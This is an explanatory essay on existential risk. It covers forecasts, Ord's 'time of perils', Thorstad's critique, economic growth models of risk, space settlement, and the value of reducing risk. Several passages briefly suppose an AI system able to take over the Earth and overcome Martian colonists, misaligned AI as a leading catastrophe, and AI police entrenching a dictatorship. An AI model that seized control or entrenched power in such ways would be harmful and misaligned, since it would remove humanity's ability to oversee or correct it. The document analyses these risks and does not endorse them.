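Like Ord's estimate, these forecasts concern a century that will happen only once, so even in 2100 there will be little evidence of which were accurate. A forecaster who gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by then gave survival a 99 percent chance, while one who gave 6 percent gave survival 94 percent. If humanity survives, that would favour the lower estimate by only 1.05 to 1.

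Superforecasters earned that label by accurately forecasting questions that resolved within about two years. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that they make up only about 1.5 percent of people who volunteered to forecast, and warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real situations. Their skill may carry over to forecasts about the next eighty years, but not enough time has passed to test this.

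Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to check. It would take several thousand forecasts of "1 in 1,000" to tell whether the events happen that often or closer to 1 in 300. Most people have no feel for the difference. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent in one format. In another, which asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

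An employee of the institute thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on participants would matter. If a change of format divided the experts' 3 percent estimate for AI by ten, it would fall below the superforecasters' estimate. The tournament's briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent, so participants had an obvious number to stay close to.

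Rees's bet with Pinker on a biological disaster is one of the few forecasts in this field to have reached its deadline. Its terms were unusually precise, yet the two men still had to rely on a forecasting website's judgement about the origin of Covid-19 to settle it. Pinker won, but if he had put the chance of such a disaster at 5 percent and Rees at 50, the outcome would have been less than twice as likely under Pinker's estimate as under Rees's.

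## What could bring the danger to an end, and when

At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and a one in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred. If the risk started at one in six but halved every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 70 percent. The chance of surviving forever would be almost the same, because hardly any risk would remain after the first ten centuries.

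### How fast the risk has to fall

A slower fall helps much less. If the risk fell by a tenth each century instead of by half, humanity's chance of surviving forever would be about 17 percent. Catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the risk per century approaches zero. If the risk were 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 12 in the next, 1 in 18 in the one after, and so on, humanity would have about a 28 percent chance of lasting a thousand centuries, and that chance would keep shrinking towards zero over longer periods. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total.

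This is why Ord defines existential security as a state in which risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post that collects the relevant passages of *The Precipice*, quotes his example. If humanity cut the risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If it kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, it would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to a fixed budget of risk that all future generations must share. The post adds that the risk need not fall forever if it becomes small enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 percent.

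Ord thinks a continuing fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. An institution that manages risk well in one century can go on doing so in the next, so the same level of effort could keep reducing the risk. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

Ord expects the precipice to last only a few centuries because humanity could not survive for long at a one-in-six risk per century. By that reasoning, the period could still end in catastrophe. It ends well only if the risk falls, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that the usual explanation of present risk suggests it will rise. If new technology made the world dangerous, the far more powerful technology of the future should make it more dangerous still.

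### Growing wiser

Ord hopes that humanity will acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience and unity. Because these belong to humanity as a whole, they could grow through better institutions even if individuals stayed the same. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how its growth would drastically reduce the risk. He also considers Bostrom's suggestion that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this a reasonable hope but far too weak, because the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold, from 20 percent per century to 0.1 percent.

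Thorstad tests the idea on two of the virtues. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, while a government cares mainly about its own citizens. But the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's people already counts a twentieth of the harm, so Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important as it is to that government now.

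This limit applies to the incentive to reduce risk, not to the reduction itself. In the earlier example of a $20 billion system for detecting pathogens, no country gained enough to pay for it alone, but a united world would have bought it at once. A modest change in incentives can therefore determine whether a protection exists at all. How far the risk then falls depends on how well the protection works, and Thorstad is right that nobody has made a detailed case for a very large fall.

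Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and official commissioners for future generations have made some governments more patient, especially on climate, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. Many voters do tolerate independent central banks, which sometimes cause hardship now to avoid inflation later. But the benefits of that hardship usually arrive within a few years, while much of the benefit of avoiding an existential catastrophe would go to people in the distant future.

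Spending gives some idea of how far humanity has to go. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Ord suggested during the Covid-19 pandemic that the world start by committing 1 percent of its output to reducing existential risk. That would have been about $850 billion in 2020, when Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on this purpose. The size of the gap makes the commitment look unlikely, but it also suggests that governments have not yet tried many of the cheapest protections, so the first few billion dollars might achieve a lot.

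### Growing richer

One economic argument for a fall in risk is that people should become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. Another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. This argument does not require people to become wiser or more patient.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this into a mathematical model while he was at Columbia University. In it, the annual risk of existential catastrophe, or hazard rate, is

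δ = *k* × *C*ᵋ ÷ *H*ᵝ,

where *C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection or safer energy, and *k* is a constant. The exponent ε gives the strength with which consumption raises risk, and β the strength with which safety lowers it. In Aschenbrenner's illustration ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so if consumption and safety both double, the risk rises by about 7 percent.

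If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if the share of resources spent on safety stays constant. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because risk seems to have grown with the economy over the past century even though that share has not obviously fallen. He says he could not find good data on the share.

When ε is moderately larger than β, survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, society moves workers and scientists into safety work fast enough for the risk to fall towards zero. For example, if γ is 1.5 and a person who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000, quadrupling their consumption to $80,000 raises that value tenfold, to $800,000. The risk then follows an upside-down U, which economists call a Kuznets curve, rising while people are too poor to pay much for safety and later falling.

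But safety research may be too hard. Let *R* be the percentage by which output per person eventually grows for each 1 percent of population growth, which depends mainly on how productive research is. If

(ε − β) ÷ β > *R*,

the risk goes on rising even when nearly everyone works on safety, and catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of *R* between 0.5 and 2. His illustrative values give 0.33 on the left-hand side, which is safe, but raising ε from 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0.67, which at the low end of the estimates is fatal. So the model supports a hopeful conclusion only for certain values of numbers that nobody has measured well.

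The model's long-run growth also comes from a growing population, but the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. Without more researchers, or machines that do their work, safety technology in the model would eventually stop improving.

Thorstad calls this "probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis" but rejects it for several reasons. People who think the risk is high mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology and would be dangerous even if nobody consumed more. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a technology that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The risk from asteroids is so small that even a tiny chance of misuse would outweigh the protection.

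Thorstad also objects that the model assumes society divides its resources in the best way, although governments undersupply global public goods and think about the next election. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made the related point that a country afraid of conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it is. This is probably the most serious objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union built their largest arsenals while they were richer than they had ever been.

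### What the revised model changes

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. In the version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology raises risk directly, which answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption. The hazard rate is now

δ = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that society allows itself. Banning a profitable but dangerous process lowers *x*, as does paying for pandemic detection.

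In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the risk doubles. But if people keep their old standard of living and use all the new capacity for safety, *x* halves, and the risk falls to half its old level. This strategy reduces risk whenever β is greater than α, which the two economists assume. Otherwise, they argue, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. Even if they are right about that, it is no reason to think the assumption is true. Their main analysis therefore leaves out the possibility, which the first model allowed for, that the world is too fragile to save.

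Under that assumption, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. When γ is exactly 1, the risk eventually falls in inverse proportion to the time that has passed, for example from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12 to 1 in 18, which is too slow for indefinite survival. Most studies put γ above 1, but they infer it from people's choices about work and investment, which may be a poor guide to what governments would give up for the survival of the species.

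Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949 and sets the annual risk in 2024 at 0.1 percent. The risk peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent. With these settings, the annual risk would take more than six centuries to fall to 0.01 percent. That is about 1 percent per century, the level at which Ord's example of existential security begins. The simulation illustrates the model and is not a forecast, but it shows that even with well-chosen policy, the world could stay dangerous for much longer than a few centuries.

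Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth often makes long-run survival more likely. If the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, a faster society spends less time at that level. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward in 2024 raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would eventually lead to a catastrophe, because even a small risk is certain to cause one if it never falls.

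The danger might instead come from developing new technologies, as in Bostrom's urn. Halting would then be safe, and faster growth might reduce the total risk, increase it or make no difference. The newest version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from that paper which adds that this rate may still have a limit if running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous.

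All of this assumes that society responds sensibly. If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances, the 2024 paper shows that speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival from well above zero to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave open how close real governments come to the best policy.

### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every civilisation must become spacefaring to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued more recently that settling space is the only way for humanity to survive in the long run. If Earth and two self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 10 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 1,000.

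The weakness in this argument is its assumption that the risks to each settlement are independent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk is just over 5 percent, and building a hundred more settlements would not bring it below 5 percent.

Thorstad argues that settlements on other planets would share the risks people worry about most. They would protect humanity well from asteroids and supervolcanoes, and perhaps from climate change and nuclear war. But if settlement removed every natural and environmental risk in Ord's table, along with nuclear war and natural pandemics, the total risk would fall only from 17.8 to 17.6 percent. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI system able to take over the Earth would fail to deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

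He is right about AI, which could reach Mars by radio in minutes. His case is weaker for pathogens, which he treats the same way. The journey to Mars takes months, so a disease that killed people within weeks would become apparent before an infected ship arrived, and people in sealed habitats could refuse to let the passengers in. A pathogen designed to go undetected for years might still get through. If settlement eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics, Ord's total would fall to 14.7 percent, a worthwhile reduction that would still not make humanity secure.

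Ćirković also points out that if nothing travels faster than light, people spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Thorstad replies that humanity will need many millennia to spread that far. Even a self-sufficient town on Mars is a long way off, because it would have to make its own medicines, computer chips and air filters.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. He says it could lead to wars between worlds, and that people who can move asteroids for mining could also use them as bombs. Distance might make such wars more likely, since settlements with little trade or contact would have less to lose from attacking each other and would find it harder to check each other's weapons. Deudney's argument applies mainly to large settlements with their own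 governments. A small refuge politically dependent on Earth would avoid most of these dangers but be less likely to survive Earth's destruction.

### Advanced AI and stable institutions

In a September 2022 comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman listed seven reasons to expect existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The table gives each reason with a doubt about it.

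| Shulman's reason | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Natural risk is already very low |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | They have to spread faster than the weapons do |
| Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | By Ord's estimate, nuclear war is a small part of the total |
| Local production lets supply chains regrow after a disaster | It could also let small groups make weapons |
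| Space settlements survive disasters on Earth | They would hardly slow a hostile AI |
| Aligned AI, which shares human aims, blocks misaligned AI | Somebody has to build the aligned AI first |
| Advanced technology makes policies stable, for example through AI police that enforce bans on weapons | A terrible policy could be just as stable |

Several of these protections are more concrete than an appeal to wisdom, and some would work without much cooperation between governments. But if Ord is right about where the danger lies, the last two rows matter most.

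Thorstad judged the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" after examining arguments about wisdom, wealth and space. He set AI aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions to treat in one paper. That was reasonable, but it limits his conclusion, since many people who accept the hypothesis do so mainly because of AI.

AI differs from the other dangers because much of its risk may come only once. If people create something more intelligent than themselves and keep control of their future, they will not have to go through that transition again. Ord's total excluding AI is 8.7 percent, so getting through the transition safely would roughly halve the risk in later centuries even if AI solved no other problem. In his 2020 interview, Ord gave figures that imply a 40 percent chance that such AI arrives this century and goes well, and a 10 percent chance that it arrives and goes badly.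 If half of the good outcomes led to lasting security, AI would be twice as likely to end the danger as to cause the catastrophe.

It is hard to establish that a good outcome would lead to security. Rethink Priorities points out that aligned AI would have to solve all the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. It might instead make the world richer without making it much safer, or speed up biotechnology so much that no one could manage the results. Humanity might also get through this dangerous period and face another one later.

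Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the case that AI will end the danger may need, and thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be less than 2 percent. But this calculation overstates the difficulty of ending the danger. Some of the premises concern the value of the future and the right moral theory, which don't affect whether the risk falls. Others tend to be true together, since an AI system that could prevent engineered pandemics could probably prevent many other disasters.

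The argument from stable policies is more general. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, in which AI systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. But extinction is also stable, and so is a dictatorship that AI police protect from every rebellion. The risks of global policing that Bostrom's proposal raised would also be harder to correct if the police never died or changed their minds. Shulman's argument therefore also depends on humanity being reasonably likely to reach a good stable state before a bad one. He puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state at more than 50 percent.

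### Centuries or years

Suppose that each century of the dangerous period carries a probability *r* of existential catastrophe and a probability *s* of reaching permanent safety, and that otherwise the danger continues. Humanity's chance of eventually reaching safety is then *s* ÷ (*r* + *s*), and the period lasts 1 ÷ (*r* + *s*) centuries on average.

| Catastrophe per century | Permanent safety per century | Chance of reaching safety | Average length of the period |
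|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1% | 6% | 5.7 centuries |
| 1 in 6 | 10% | 38% | 3.8 centuries |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 centuries |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 centuries |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 9.1 centuries |

In the top three rows, the period lasts a few centuries at most, as Ord expects, but humanity's prospects range from terrible to good. So two people can agree on how long the danger will last and still disagree sharply about whether anyone will survive it. *Duration of the time of perils*, an EA Forum entry by Pablo, notes that Shulman also expects the period to last a few centuries. Shulman bases this on specific technologies that would raise *s*, whereas Ord's argument from unsustainable risk depends on *r*.

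Nobody has a good way to estimate *s*, because humanity has never become permanently safe from anything comparable. Smallpox is the nearest example, but stocks of the virus still exist in two laboratories. The estimates of a few centuries also assume that technology will keep developing at roughly its present speed.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, question that assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that once AI can do most research, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. New weapons, new ways to seize power and new defences would then arrive in quick succession. If they are right, humanity could reach a lasting outcome, good or bad, within years of building such AI. Progress might be slower in fields that need large factories or long experiments, such as drug trials.

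If a century of inventions arrived in ten years, the effect on the total risk would depend on the source of the risk. In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with no change in policy, a risk that comes only from living with dangerous technology would fall to a tenth, because people would spend a tenth of the time at each stage of technology. If each invention carried its own fixed risk, the total would stay the same. If doubling the speed of invention quadrupled the annual risk, because inspectors and lawmakers could not keep up, the total would rise tenfold.

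The last case is a serious worry for anything that depends on governments. They took thirteen years to agree on the ozone treaty. If invention were ten times faster, a delay that long would be like taking 130 years to respond today. Defences that AI systems could design and install themselves, such as fixes for insecure software, might keep pace, but a treaty between rival powers would still require their leaders to trust each other.

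## Whether high risk now makes reducing it more valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high existential risk often doesn't make reducing it more valuable, even though people usually have more reason to prevent a likely disaster than an unlikely one. His reason is that the same high risk that makes a catastrophe likely this century also makes humanity unlikely to survive the centuries after it, so preventing a catastrophe now would protect a shorter expected future.

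Thorstad challenges what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Many people who hold this view also put the risk this century at around one in six or one in five. Thorstad accepts their ethics for the sake of argument, including the view that the world is better if it contains more happy people. He argues that their two beliefs are compatible only if the danger will soon pass.

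### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski developed. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that the risk is the same *r* in every century, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Humanity's chance of completing *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the future is worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

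This is *v* times the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to complete.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The probability that this prevents an extinction is *fr*. If it does, humanity keeps the present century, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth

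*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk is the same in every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20 percent per century, the cut gives a 2 percent chance of saving a future worth five centuries, and at 2 percent, it gives a 0.2 percent chance of saving a future worth fifty. In both cases, the cut is worth a tenth of a century.

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century of human life. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so cutting the risk by one trillionth of its level is worth about ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. But cutting the risk by 1 percent is worth eight billion years of life, which is enormous, though far short of astronomical.

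### Different cuts and more valuable futures

The simple model compares equal fractional reductions in risk, but halving a risk of 20 percent may be harder than halving a risk of 2 percent. If the same effort removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the effort is worth less on the pessimist's view. Reducing the risk from *r* to *r* − *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, so removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2 percent.

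In this model, high risk makes the work more valuable only if the same effort removes a larger fraction of a large risk than of a small one. That could easily happen if the risk is high because governments have neglected cheap precautions. Thorstad's result covers the value of a given reduction in risk, but not how much effort that reduction takes.

Future centuries may also be better than this one, or contain more people. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value. It covers three cases, in which a century's value grows in proportion to its number, counting from this one, or to the square or cube of that number.

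| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises the optimists' figures far more, because pessimists do not expect humanity to reach the best centuries. Cubic growth might occur if settlers spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. *High risk, low reward* urges caution about this case, since the expansion would have to begin soon and demographers expect the population to shrink.

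Exponential growth could overturn the result. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future has infinite expected value when each century is at least 25 percent better than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.2 percent a year. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last forever. If income per person grew at 2.1 percent a year from $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He also argues that wellbeing does not rise in proportion to wealth, giving the example of Elon Musk, who is over a million times richer than Thorstad but not a million times better off.

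People today might also be able to reduce the risk in all centuries at once. Cutting it by a fraction *f* is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century before the cut. With *r* at 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. Even a permanent cut of 90 percent, which would leave a risk of 2 percent per century, is worth only 45 centuries.

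### The price of biosecurity

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this reasoning to an influential estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 percent, and that humanity, if it avoided extinction, would keep a population of ten billion for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 percent per century, the spending would save each year of life for about 13 cents.

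This leaves out everything else that might end humanity first. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions those charities are more cost-effective.

However, $250 is still far less than the tens of thousands of dollars many governments will pay to save a year of life. The result depends much more on the size of the biological risk. At Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate, 1.6 in a million per century, saving a year of life costs about $3 million.

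### A dangerous period that ends

The time of perils hypothesis changes the calculation because it lets risk be high now without being high later. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and *r*ₗ afterwards. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

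The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The second covers the safe future and is the product of *fr* (the chance that the cut prevents an extinction this century), the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the value of what follows.

The next table sets *r* at 20 percent and *f* at a tenth, and again counts in centuries like the present one.

| Post-peril risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
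|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* gives 160 as the value of risk reduction when the post-peril risk is 0.1 percent, but the formula gives 16 at that risk and reaches 160 only at 0.01 percent. Risk reduction is therefore extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has hardly any chance of reaching the safe future, and the value falls back to 0.1, as in the simple model.

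Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend, with a long, happy life to follow, and should spend a great deal on staying alive. The other is in danger for a year, has about a 4 in 10³⁶ chance of surviving it, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The formula also supports the ordinary intuition that higher present risk makes reducing it more valuable, provided the dangerous period is short. The second term is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*, so for a dangerous period of two centuries, risk reduction becomes more valuable as *r* rises, up to 50 percent. In that case, with a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about one century if that risk is 1 percent and 16 centuries if it is 20 percent. For a period of ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of 10 percent and then declines.

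Thorstad, who doubts the hypothesis, concludes that pessimism usually weakens the case for reducing existential risk. In a blog post on *High risk, low reward*, he writes that many people in these debates "may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents". Vanderbilt University's 2023 headline, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, could misrepresent this result. In the models, the value of reducing risk depends on whether risk is actually low in later centuries, and feeling optimistic does not lower that risk.

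### If the danger might be temporary

Even a small chance that the danger will pass can make reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01 percent a century, and a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent a century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries. That is a tenth of its value if the danger were certain to pass, but 160 times its value if the danger were certain never to end.

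*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this reply to Thorstad and suggests a 5 or 10 percent probability that something, such as a benign world power or settlements in space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. In his comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman notes that if the chance of lasting safety is better than even, civilisation's life expectancy is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as it would be if lasting safety were certain.

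Uncertainty about risk makes reducing it now more valuable only if the uncertainty is specifically about later centuries. If the risk is the same in every century and equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent, the expected future is about 500 centuries long, almost entirely because of the low-risk case. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds only a tenth of a century to the expected future, because it adds that much in either case.

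In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) extends the argument by supposing a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would avoid all the others before reaching it. Together these make reducing risk 100 times less valuable than it would be if both were certain. He thinks this hardly matters, because some estimates of the number of future people are as high as 10⁵².

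In reply to a similar objection, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true can produce astronomical value on many assumptions. But he argued that the form of the hypothesis matters. He distinguished a version in which risk falls by a factor of 10,000 and never rises again from one in which it falls that far but sometimes rises again, when people invent new weapons or reckless leaders take power.

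Reducing the present risk is worth far less if the safety that follows is temporary. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries the risk falls to 0.01 percent, but that after every 50 safe centuries another two arrive with a risk of 20 percent each. Cutting the present risk by a tenth is then worth 2.3 centuries, compared with 160 if the low risk were permanent, even though humanity would spend 96 percent of its time in safety. Most of the value therefore comes from the chance of permanent safety, and evidence that the risk will fall for a while does little to show that it will stay low.

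Thorstad also sees his argument as one of several that each lower estimates of the future's value by one or more orders of magnitude. Another is that population may not grow to fill the available space. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* cites a projection in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Even with no existential risk, that would be equivalent to two or three centuries at today's population. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there is a 1 percent chance of a very large population, the estimate falls only by a factor of 100.

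He is right that a handful of such discounts cannot cancel a number like 10⁵². But his conclusion then depends on small probabilities of gigantic futures, which many people are reluctant to act on. A commenter, mhendric, observed under his post that the argument also needs a new premise. The original required only dangerous technology and a large future, but his version also requires some technology that can make all the other risks negligible. People who do not believe in superintelligent AI may not accept that premise. Rethink Priorities warns that anyone who relies only on aligned AI to end the danger may have to base their decisions on a probability of less than 1 percent.

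### Rethink Priorities' models

A model that counts time in centuries is poorly suited to a policy that lasts only until the next election. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years and lets the effect of an action last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is about 0.22 percent a year for a century (20 percent in total), and then 0.01 percent a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years there is worth about 28.6 years of the present world.

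He also calculated the value of a much smaller action, which cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The table gives the action's value in years of the present world. "Great filters" are periods of unusually high risk, so the time of perils hypothesis is the case with one filter.

| Future risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
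| One great filter | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Gradually declining | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

When value stays constant over time, the action is worth about four hours of the world's life if the risk never falls, and a little over three days if humanity faces one dangerous period. When value grows cubically, the first figure is about 700 times larger and the second about 6 million times larger. So the action's value might be astronomical if the future is both safe and growing in value, but not if only one of these is true.

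A second great filter reduces the value of lowering risk now by only about 18 percent, because a long period of safety still follows it. An endless series of such dangerous periods removes nearly all of the value.

Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most actions last longer than 50 years. Political and technological change weakens them, and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later. If humanity faces one great filter and value is constant, making an action's effect last 50 years instead of five makes the action ten times as valuable. Making the effect last 500 years instead of 50 only doubles the action's value, since most of the danger has passed by then.

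### People alive now

The simple model treats this century as one of many, but most people alive today will not live to see the next one. For them, a high risk in 2200 does not make survival until 2100 less valuable. If extinction would deprive the present population of a total of *L* years of life, cutting its probability *r* by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *r* × *L* to them. This value rises in direct proportion to *r*, as common sense suggests.

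Some defenders of work to reduce existential risk argue from its benefits to people alive today. In the podcast *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, Shulman says the work passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at the prices US agencies already pay to save lives, even if the distant future is given no weight.

Suppose that extinction would take an average of 20 years of life from each of eight billion people, since many would have died of other causes before it happened. If the biological risk is 2 percent, using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion to cut it by 1 percent would save 32 million years of life, at about $7,800 each. That is good value for a government but almost 80 times the price at the best global health charities. If the risk is 0.1 percent, each year of life would cost about $156,000, which most governments would refuse to pay.

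On this argument, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how large the risk is now, and not at all on how long the dangerous period lasts. *High risk, low reward* concedes that some efforts may be worth their cost for the benefit to people alive today alone, and that its models do little to challenge those efforts. Rethink Priorities thinks work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animals, counting only the next few generations. This would justify spending much more on existential risk than the world does now, but it would not make it more important than everything else.

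### Whether faster science is worth the danger

A government that funds science faces a similar choice, because research brings both cures and weapons. Clancy (2024), at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, weighed these benefits and dangers in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a revised version of his 2023 study. He assumes that science makes people richer and healthier, but that at some point it will let many more people engineer deadly viruses. The annual risk of a biological disaster then jumps, and faster science makes this happen sooner. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils". He leaves out AI because private laboratories drive its progress, whereas universities still do most of the basic research in biology.

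In Clancy's preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers cannot end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile as long as they raise the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million extra deaths a year with today's population. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply far fewer deaths, so even terrible pandemics do not outweigh the benefits of faster science if they cannot end civilisation.

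The same forecasts give some support to the idea that the danger is temporary. The median expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity at 1.2 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Averaged over each period, these figures imply an annual risk of about 0.15 percent until 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 percent after that. The superforecasters' medians imply a smaller rise in annual risk and almost no later fall. Both patterns are rough, since few people think carefully about the difference between two distant dates.

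The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, speeding up science is a mistake on the experts' figures for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is far higher on the superforecasters' figures, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the risk falls.

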